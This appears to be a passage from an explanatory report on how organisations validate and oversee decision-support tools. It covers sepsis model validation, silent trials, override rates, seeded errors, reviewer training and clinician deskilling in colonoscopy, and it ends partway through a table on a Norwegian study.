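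## How can an organisation test whether the process works?

Before an organisation looks at any results, it should write down which decision the tool informs, what counts as a wrong decision, and what it will compare the new process with. A hospital that buys an alert for a dangerous infection may want doctors to start treatment sooner or nurses to spend less time on screening, and the tool could achieve one without the other.

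The organisation should also decide in advance which cases count. In Yorke's test with parliamentary questions, the main set-up was right 69.6% of the time, but 79.0% of the time on the questions where all eight set-ups agreed, although none of its answers had changed. A supplier could raise its accuracy figure in the same way by dropping "unclear" cases after seeing the answers. Results also depend on the exact set-up, and even when Yorke changed nothing, 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once in five runs. The organisation should therefore run a language model more than once on the same cases.

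### Local validation and the Epic sepsis model

Local validation means testing a tool on the organisation's own cases before relying on it. The usual example of why this matters is a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

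In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were for patients with sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

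In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that the researchers and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition relied on billing codes. Epic had not miscalculated. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score tells a doctor little if that doctor has already ordered them.

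Those results describe the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had adjusted it this way. The second version performed better than the first at all four, but its results still varied.

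| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. The last row also matters, because the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis before the model had a usable score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Michigan's 60% therefore applies to only 70% of its sepsis patients, which means the model caught about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients. The same software could catch fewer at a hospital with a slower laboratory.

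The result also depends on what the hospital counts. To find one case of sepsis at any point in a hospital stay, staff would have to check four to eight high scores. To find one that begins within the next four hours, they would have to check 24 to 69. The second figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Some of the latter may have little reason to switch soon, since the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, but each would have to test the model locally to know how well it performs there.

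### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the organisation runs the tool on live cases without showing the output to the people making the decisions. Unlike a test on old records, this shows whether the data arrive in time and how many flags staff would face at each hour of the day. At all four health systems, for example, high sepsis scores were most common just after admission.

A silent trial also keeps the tool from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the tool's prediction would then count as correct. Wong and colleagues say that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which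 makes a large distortion less likely.

The trial has to run long enough to include enough serious cases. If 2% of cases are serious, 5,000 cases will contain about 100 of them. If the tool flags 60 of those, its true catch rate could be from about 50% to 70%.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what to do if the silent tool flags a patient or child who seems to be in immediate danger. One solution is to have a person outside the team read the highest scores, step in when necessary, and record each case so that the analysts can allow for it.

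### A trial of tool and staff together

A silent trial can't show what staff will do with the output. To test that, the organisation has to randomise which staff get the tool, or which cases they get it for, as the trials in Kenya and Colorado did. It should also record what the tool alone would have decided, for comparison.

Such trials need many cases when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 5% to 4%, an organisation needs about 6,700 cases in each group. A small organisation could instead give its reviewers old cases with known outcomes and show them the tool's output for a random half. This is quicker, but reviewers will probably be more careful than usual because they know they are being tested and have no queue of cases waiting.

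### Stopping rules

The organisation should agree before launch what results would make it suspend the tool, who can order this, and how staff would work while it is suspended. These decisions get harder after launch because staff come to depend on the tool, as the hospitals in the sepsis study did. Official guidance usually recommends testing but leaves the organisation to set the limits.

An organisation might check 100 random decisions each month and pause the process if more than 10 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, this rule would cause a needless pause about once in 90 months. If the rate jumps to 15%, it would trigger a pause in about nine months out of ten. But a rise to 8% would trigger a pause in fewer than one month in five, so a small decline could continue for a long time. To detect small declines sooner, the organisation would have to check more cases or combine the results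 of several months.

### What an override rate hides

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the tool, because the software records overrides automatically. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 10,000 cases and is wrong in 500. Reviewers check every case and override 200 recommendations, 120 of them correctly.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 9,420 | 380 | 9,800 |
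| Reviewer overrides | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The reviewers caught 24% of the tool's errors, but they also turned 80 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. Together with the 380 errors they missed, that left 460 wrong decisions, only 40 fewer than without any review. At six minutes a case, the reviews took 1,000 hours, or 25 hours for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile if an error leaves a child in danger, but not if it sends a letter to the wrong department.

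A manager who knows only that staff override 2% of recommendations can't tell whether the reviews reduce errors or how much time each avoided error takes, because the rate is the same however many overrides are right. If all 200 overrides had been right, 300 wrong decisions would remain and each error avoided would have taken five hours. If 100 had been right and 100 wrong, there would be 500 wrong decisions, the same as using the tool alone. If only 40 had been right, there would be 620.

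An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have deferred too readily, or the tool may usually have been right. A sudden change in how often reviewers follow a tool is still worth investigating, as is a large difference between reviewers with similar cases.

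### Checking decisions after launch

To fill in the rest of the table, the organisation has to find out which decisions were right. It could begin with the 200 overrides. A careful second look at half an hour each would take 100 hours. It would show that 120 overrides were right and 80 were wrong, so the reviewers prevented 40 more errors than they caused.

This would not uncover the 380 errors that the reviewers accepted. To estimate how many errors were accepted, the organisation needs to check a random sample of accepted recommendations. Checking 500 would take 250 hours and find about 19 errors, which would suggest that the reviewers had missed between 210 and 550 in total. Even this rough estimate would mean that they had caught between about 18% and 36% of all errors, so the organisation would know that they were missing most of them.

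If the tool flags cases, the sample also has to include some that it did not flag. If 10 of 865 unflagged cases are serious, a random sample of 100 has nearly a 30% chance of missing all 10. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the tool's confidence is low, and covering different groups of people. It also points out that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has happened and doesn't help people whose cases nobody checks. An organisation can help some of those people by searching for similar cases whenever it finds an error.

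The second reviewer should not see the tool's output or the first decision. Even then, two people can make the same mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier laboratory work in which, if one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Second reviewers therefore need more time or better information than the first. When the two disagree, someone has to establish who was right.

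Appeals take less work to collect, but as with Michigan's fraud findings, the share that succeed is not an error rate. People also don't appeal against mistakes in their favour. The reasons appeals succeed are more useful, because a single case can expose a fault that affects thousands of others.

Later outcomes, such as whether a patient came back sicker, are often the best evidence, but they may exist only for some cases. The sepsis researchers could not count patients who had sepsis but never received cultures and antibiotics. If the model gave such a patient a low score, that score would count as a correct prediction, although both the model and the staff had missed the illness. The hospital would need doctors to examine the full records of some untreated patients, chosen at random, because more data of the same kind would contain the same error.

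### Threat image projection

Airports have long used seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Their version, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, puts the usual share at 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the officer inspects the bag's image again without the projection. In the EU, officers who find too few of the projected threats must take extra training.

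Officers' scores on projected threats predict how well they find real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real weapons or dummy bombs through in their bags. An officer whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the item. But officers caught a smaller share of the test items (79%) than of the projected threats, so the scores overstate how many real threats they would find.

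Judging one person takes many projections. After about 100, roughly 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them, and the rest was chance. The researchers recommend at least 80% before a score has consequences such as compulsory training. By the last six months of the study, reaching 80% required 324 projections, and about four in five officers had not seen that many. Scores had risen so close to the maximum that they barely separated good officers from average ones. The officers may have improved or begun to recognise the images.

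Some projected threats are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 officers rate 600 images from their own airport, and the officers found 34% unrealistic. An unrealistic image might show a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. Officers found 65% of images unrealistic when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat into a bag.

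Airports also hope that projected threats keep officers alert, because people overlook things they rarely see. In one experiment that Chen and Howe cite, people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T that was present in only 10% of displays. Students found more of these Ts, without making more false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on them. When students looked for two different letters, however, the benefit was mostly limited to the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays.

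Chen and Howe had less success with images made to resemble tumours. Inserting extra targets made people find more of the real ones but also raise more false alarms, which suggests that they had become more willing to report a target without getting better at recognising one. The experiment had only 13 or 14 initial readers in each arrangement, and 44% of the images contained a target, a far higher share than at an airport. None of these studies compared airport officers working with and without projected threats, so there is better evidence that the method measures performance than that it improves it.

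An organisation can also use the results to test working conditions. EU rules limit officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, officers worked for up to an hour in a separate room. They found fewer projected threats as time went on only when they had to inspect many images per minute. An airport that got this result could slow the queue instead of retraining its officers.

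### Seeded errors in casework

A welfare office or hospital can make seeded errors by taking old cases whose right answer it knows, changing the personal details and attaching a wrong output. The software must stop the reviewer's decisions on these cases before they affect anyone, and should then tell the reviewer that the case was a test. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that seeded errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes. If they are all falsely high scores, reviewers may get no better at noticing falsely low ones.

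Reviewers with a 24% catch rate would be expected to catch about 24 of 100 seeded errors. Chance could easily shift the result by about eight percentage points either way, so the organisation would learn only that the true rate is probably between 16% and 32%. Halving that margin takes more than 400 seeded errors. If ten reviewers share 100 of them, each gets ten, and the margin for one person is about 26 points, which is far too wide to rank anyone. Still, at six minutes each, 100 extra cases add only ten hours to the 1,000 that the reviews already take.

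The eight points allow only for chance variation. If the seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too high no matter how many are used. Staff may also recognise a seeded case because the caseworker's name is unfamiliar or the file has no recent letters. An organisation can check for this by asking a few reviewers to pick out the seeded cases from a mixed pile. It can then replace the ones they identify.

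Seeded errors also show which errors reviewers catch, but not how often they reject correct outputs. The airport's scores had the same gap, so an officer who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. An organisation that uses seeded errors therefore also has to recheck a sample of real overrides.

### Measures that staff learn to satisfy

A manager who thinks a 2% override rate is too low might set a target of 5%. In the 10,000-case example, reviewers would need 300 more overrides to reach it. If they met the target by overriding randomly chosen recommendations that they would otherwise have accepted, they would correct about 12 errors and create about 288, raising the number of wrong decisions from 460 to 736.

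Pressure can also lower the override rate. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers could change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. It also says that staff handling Robodebt notices had targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

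Tests with seeded errors are harder to pass by going through the motions. But some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores, which gives officers a reason to learn what projected threats look like. Covert tests with real objects check for this, because there is no projected image to recognise. A casework organisation could compare its seeded results with blind reviews of real decisions. If staff catch 80% of the seeded errors but only 24% of the real ones, the seeded cases are too easy or staff have learned to spot them.

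## What should staff be taught, and does training work?

Training is an obvious remedy for reviewers who miss most of a tool's errors, and it costs less than hiring more reviewers. Practice on cases where the tool fails has worked better than lessons on how AI works, although the studies are small. The lessons have had mixed results, and in one experiment they mainly made people reject more correct advice.

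### Training for different jobs

Health Education England, then the body responsible for training NHS staff in England, used interviews to sort healthcare workers into five roles. Shapers set national policy, Drivers lead local organisations and decide what to buy, and Creators build tools. Embedders install, test and monitor the tools, and Users work with the output. One person can have several roles, and a team can divide advanced knowledge among its members.

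All users need training on the particular product they use. How much more they need depends on the risk, so a receptionist whose software books appointments needs less than a doctor who uses a tool for diagnosis. The doctor should also learn what to do when the tool's output conflicts with their own view, and how to explain to a patient what part the tool played.

Drivers need to know what to ask a supplier. Health Education England's list of questions includes whether the developer's data suit the local patients, and whether it is clear what counts as product failure and what counts as human error. If a hospital hasn't settled that distinction before a patient is harmed, it will be negotiating with a supplier that has an incentive to blame the doctor.

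Embedders need the most technical knowledge. They test the tool on local cases, plan for breakdowns, and write and update the Users' training. The interviewees considered Embedders one of the least common roles in the NHS workforce, so a hospital could easily buy a tool that nobody on its staff can test or train others to use.

This scheme has no separate role for supervisors, which is a gap because in many organisations they approve exceptions, hear complaints about the tool and decide how to treat someone whose override went wrong. They need to know how to interpret an override rate. Senior managers set staffing levels, so they need to be able to work out how many proper reviews their staff have time for.

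Those who configure or vet a tool also need practice in turning principles into design choices. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe three-hour sessions with only half an hour of theory. Groups of up to seven then spend 90 minutes on a realistic case, picking out the serious problems and choosing measures to address them. The researchers based their advice on pilot sessions and did not test whether participants later designed or reviewed systems better.

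### What people who decide with a tool should know

*Task 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), says training should cover the basics of machine learning, the limits of the tool, and the dangers of trusting it too much or too little. Staff should also learn to apply a result to the individual case, because the tool's output describes a pattern across many people. NHS Scotland's *Ethical use of DSS*, part of a competency framework for decision support systems, has staff demonstrate their knowledge by answering questions, including whether they can weigh the risks of relying too heavily on a tool against the risks of not using it.

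Both standards are sensible but general. A social worker could meet them without knowing what a score of 16 means in her own office. Training on a particular tool should therefore begin with what its makers built it to predict, which in Allegheny County is removal from home, not harm. Staff should also know what information the tool lacks. The Colorado tool, for example, lacks the newest report.

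Staff then need the error rates on local cases, in a form they can use. In the earlier example of a tool that flags 135 of 1,000 cases, about 30% of the flagged cases are serious, compared with about 1% of the others. A flag is therefore a good reason to look closely, even though most flags are false alarms. An unflagged case can still be serious.

Many people also need help with probabilities. A 30% risk means that about 30 of 100 similar cases turn out to be serious. If a reviewer closes one such case and hears no more about it, that doesn't show that the tool was wrong, because a 30% risk is not a prediction that the case will be serious. It takes many cases to tell whether the 30% is right.

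The wording of a warning also matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had volunteers classify images of invented tissue samples with help from a tool that was wrong 20% of the time. Volunteers who read that it was 20% wrong followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions than those who read that it was 80% correct. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias gave some protection, but people given both the warning and the tool still made more errors than people working alone. People do this task well without help, so the tool had little to offer them. Still, a training sheet can say "wrong in 20 of every 100 cases" instead of "80% accurate" at no extra cost.

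Trainers should show staff real local examples of the kinds of case the tool gets wrong, such as families new to the area who have no records there. Staff should also practise overriding an output on a test version of the software. They need to know who must approve an override and what reason to record. The reason should be a fact ("the grandmother has moved in") rather than "professional judgement".

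Reporting a fault is a separate skill from overriding the tool, because an override corrects one case but leaves the fault in place. Staff need to know who receives a report and what to put in it, including the details needed to find the record. Border staff using Helios had to leave those details out.

### Meeting the tool's failures in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing a tool fail teaches people more than a warning does. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check all of this against the life support system's readings.

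The students first learned to find and fix faults without the aid in a four-hour session. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail. During this training it worked perfectly for half the students but missed two of ten faults for the others, and the researchers told this second group afterwards which faults they had not noticed. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

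| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little. One real failure during the test seems to have taught the warned students what the others had learned in training. Learning this way harms no one in a simulation, but in a hospital the first failure may mean that a patient's cancer is missed.

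Training with missed alarms did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs in which the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. People seem to learn which part of a tool to distrust, so training has to include every important way the tool can fail.

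Staff who use a tool that scores cases should practise on files with scores that are too high, too low or based on outdated records. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong advice and a pause whenever the output conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside. The practice files should also include plenty of correct outputs, and trainers should tell staff how often the tool is wrong in real use. Otherwise staff may think it fails much more often than it does.

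The spacecraft experiment was tiny, and participants were tested right after the training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The participants were also students who had first encountered the aid that day. An experienced caseworker who has already formed a view of the tool over hundreds of cases might learn less from two staged failures.

Training that teaches staff to watch for particular failures goes out of date when the tool changes. A new version may stop making those mistakes and start making others. The meaning of a score can change too. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory, for example, would have to relearn what counts as a high score on Epic's sepsis model. A changed threshold may need only a short briefing, but a new kind of error requires new practice cases. A supplier can replace a language model without changing anything on the screen, so the organisation should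 insist on being told beforehand.

### Teaching people about AI in general

Many AI courses teach how the technology works and where it tends to fail, without reference to any one tool. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short version on 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. A random half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its risks and how to use it wisely. The others read only a brief introduction. All the students then decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Half of the answers were wrong.

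Those who read the full text used 49% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they rejected 37% of its correct answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they made the right choice about whether to use an answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the other group. The text seems to have made them more suspicious in general without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

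Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which warning people that a tool does worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The Estonian experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

A longer and more practical course had more success. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils predicted whether a question would get a good answer from a language model, tried it, judged the answer and improved the question. Two days later, they used a language model to solve six science problems on topics the workshop had not covered. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a question that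 left out important information.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these poor questions, while the other pupils accepted 67%. When they accepted one, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Unlike in the Estonian study, they were not noticeably more likely to reject the good questions. Their final scores were modestly higher. However, the school assigned whole classes to the groups according to the timetable, so the 76 pupils in the workshop group may have differed from the 40 in the other group to begin with.

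Both studies tested teenagers, who had no professional knowledge to check the model's answers against. The closest evidence on professionals is the Pakistani trial, in which trained physicians still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. Training did not make them immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped because all of them had taken the same course.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors who could consult a language model scored 71.4% on written cases, compared with 42.6% for those who could not. Both groups had received AI training, so the difference measures the effect of access to the model and does not support the paper's claim of a critical need for AI education. The model alone scored about 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even after training they often failed to take its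 good advice.

### Knowledge, confidence and decisions

A course can improve staff's knowledge, confidence or decisions, and organisations usually measure whichever is easiest. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but their decisions were no better. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the model or how well they did.

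More confidence after training may even be a bad sign. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reports that family doctors and internists scored higher on test cases after taking a course and with AI to help them, and became more willing to use AI in their work. No group used AI without the course, so the higher scores may reflect the AI alone. If so, the course could have made doctors more willing to use the tool without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

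Training should aim for what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Measuring it requires both the share of wrong outputs that staff reject and the share of correct outputs that they accept. If a course raises one share by lowering the other, it has only made staff more or less suspicious of the tool.

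An organisation can measure whether its own training works. One with 40 reviewers, for example, could train a random 20 now and give the rest the same course in three months. Just before the second group starts, all 40 would decide the same 20 old cases with known outcomes, including ten where the tool's output is wrong. Each group would then make 200 decisions on wrong outputs, which is probably enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share rejected. Testing after three months would also show whether the benefit lasts, which neither the spacecraft study nor the French one could. The AI literacy provisions of the EU's AI Act may be a reason to keep attendance records, but those records don't measure whether the training worked.

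### Does training shift the blame?

Critics object that training lets an organisation blame its staff for problems the organisation created. After staff attend a session on automation bias, a manager can respond to the next serious failure by saying the reviewers were warned. Training also does not give reviewers more time if they have too little for a proper review.

Research on attention supports the critics. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, found that people fail to check automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. The Pakistani trial's registration record, in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists tiredness on long shifts and pressure to put efficiency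 before thoroughness among the likely causes of uncritical acceptance.

Changing what the screen shows can also help people whom training has not fully protected against bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained planted errors in three. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is, and a traffic light for each piece of advice based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a course taken months earlier, the traffic light gave them evidence about the case in front of them. It would be less useful if the rating models tend to make the same mistakes as the model giving the advice.

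Training can still help. In the spacecraft experiment, both groups had the same aid and the same workload, but the students who had seen the aid fail were much better at noticing its first miss. About a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked every reading needed to disprove it. More time might not have helped them, because they had the evidence but did not see what it meant. Reviewers also need training to recognise and report faults in the tool, which is one of the few ways they can assign blame correctly.

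The critics are right about how organisations can misuse training, but an organisation can guard against this by testing trained staff under real conditions. It could give them one set of cases at the usual pace and a similar set with twice the time. If staff catch 24% of the tool's errors at the usual pace and 60% with more time, the caseload is the main problem, and sending them on another course would avoid dealing with it. If extra time makes no difference, they may need better information or more knowledge of the work itself.

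## Do professionals lose skill when a tool does part of their work?

Some professionals lose skill, but the evidence varies with the skill and how much of the work the tool takes over. The clearest case is an accounting firm whose staff could no longer do a task that software had done for years. Among experienced doctors who still do most of the work themselves, one study found that performance dropped without the tool, and two others did not. Learners seem to be at more risk when a tool gives them the answer than when it only points out where to look.

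### How a skill could fade

The simplest explanation for lost skill is lack of practice. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) summarises accounts in which doctors who hand a task to a tool have fewer chances to repeat it and to learn from having their mistakes corrected.

Attention can drop much sooner than skill. People who expect a tool to point out what matters may search less carefully. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during bowel examinations when a detection tool was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected a tool to help.

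The job can also change from doing the work to monitoring it, as Bainbridge described for control room operators. A caseworker who once pieced together a family's history from the files may now read a score and look for reasons to doubt it. Checking the score uses some of the same knowledge but gives less practice at finding the relevant facts and deciding what they mean together.

Deskilling shows up as a drop in a person's performance without the tool, but a trainee has no earlier performance to compare. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026) uses "never-skilling" for cases where a tool arrives so early in training that the trainee never acquires the basics. To detect this, an organisation has to compare trainees who learned with the tool to trainees who learned without it.

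People can also learn a tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool regularly fails to mark flat growths, and a trainee concludes that flat areas are harmless. The trainee may go on ignoring flat areas when the tool is off. The trainee's overall score could hide this if they are very good at finding other growths. Extra practice would not help unless a person rather than the tool told the trainee what they had missed.

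### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed, but patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals use the rate to measure skill.

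Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced a tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The tool, which marks suspected polyps on the screen, switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

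| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the tool, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In 1,000 colonoscopies, doctors would find an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

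The last row of the table shows that detection with the tool, at 25.3%, was no better than before the doctors had it. It may have been worse, although that difference could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the months after the tool's introduction would miss this and conclude that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in randomised trials of these tools may also have grown used to them and become worse without them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with a tool and 36.7% without one. If those doctors had lost skill, part of the 8-point difference would reflect that loss rather than an improvement from the tool. Zhou points out that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had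 been using a tool.

The adenomas that the Polish doctors stopped finding may mostly have been less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

The fall was also uneven. The figures for the four centres work out as follows.

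| Centre | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, tool off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Detection fell at every centre, but most at the two that had started highest. Doctors there may have had more skill to lose, or those centres may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. Either would produce the same pattern in the data. Without centre 3, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that is not quite statistically significant.

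### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both changes, but they could not fully adjust for why patients were having the examination, because the reason was unknown for 37% of them.

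Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the tool arrived, up from 795 in the three months before. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that fatigue or haste alone could have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The results with the tool on are consistent with this, since haste would have lowered detection whether or not the tool was on, and the tool could have made up part of the loss.

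Zhou notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A drop in that time would have shown that the doctors were hurrying, but not why, because doctors who rely on a tool may also hurry.

Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience can lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. In a letter that shares the title of the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar possibility they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust a tool to spot polyps may put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a polyp. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the tool is absent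 or wrong.

A doctor who has lost the habit of watching closely may recover after a reminder, while one who has lost the skill of recognising a subtle adenoma needs to practise. The Polish data don't show which of these happened, but either can lead a doctor to miss an adenoma when the tool is off.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised the concern that doctors using a tool look for its marks instead of polyps. This could matter most for sessile serrated lesions. They are harder to see than ordinary adenomas, and the Polish detection rate did not include them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any loss of skill might be larger for these lesions.

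Budzyń and Romańczyk earlier told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". By December 2025, in their reply to the letters, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. The later position fits the evidence better.

### Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. The closest attempt to repeat that study comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

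| | Before | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
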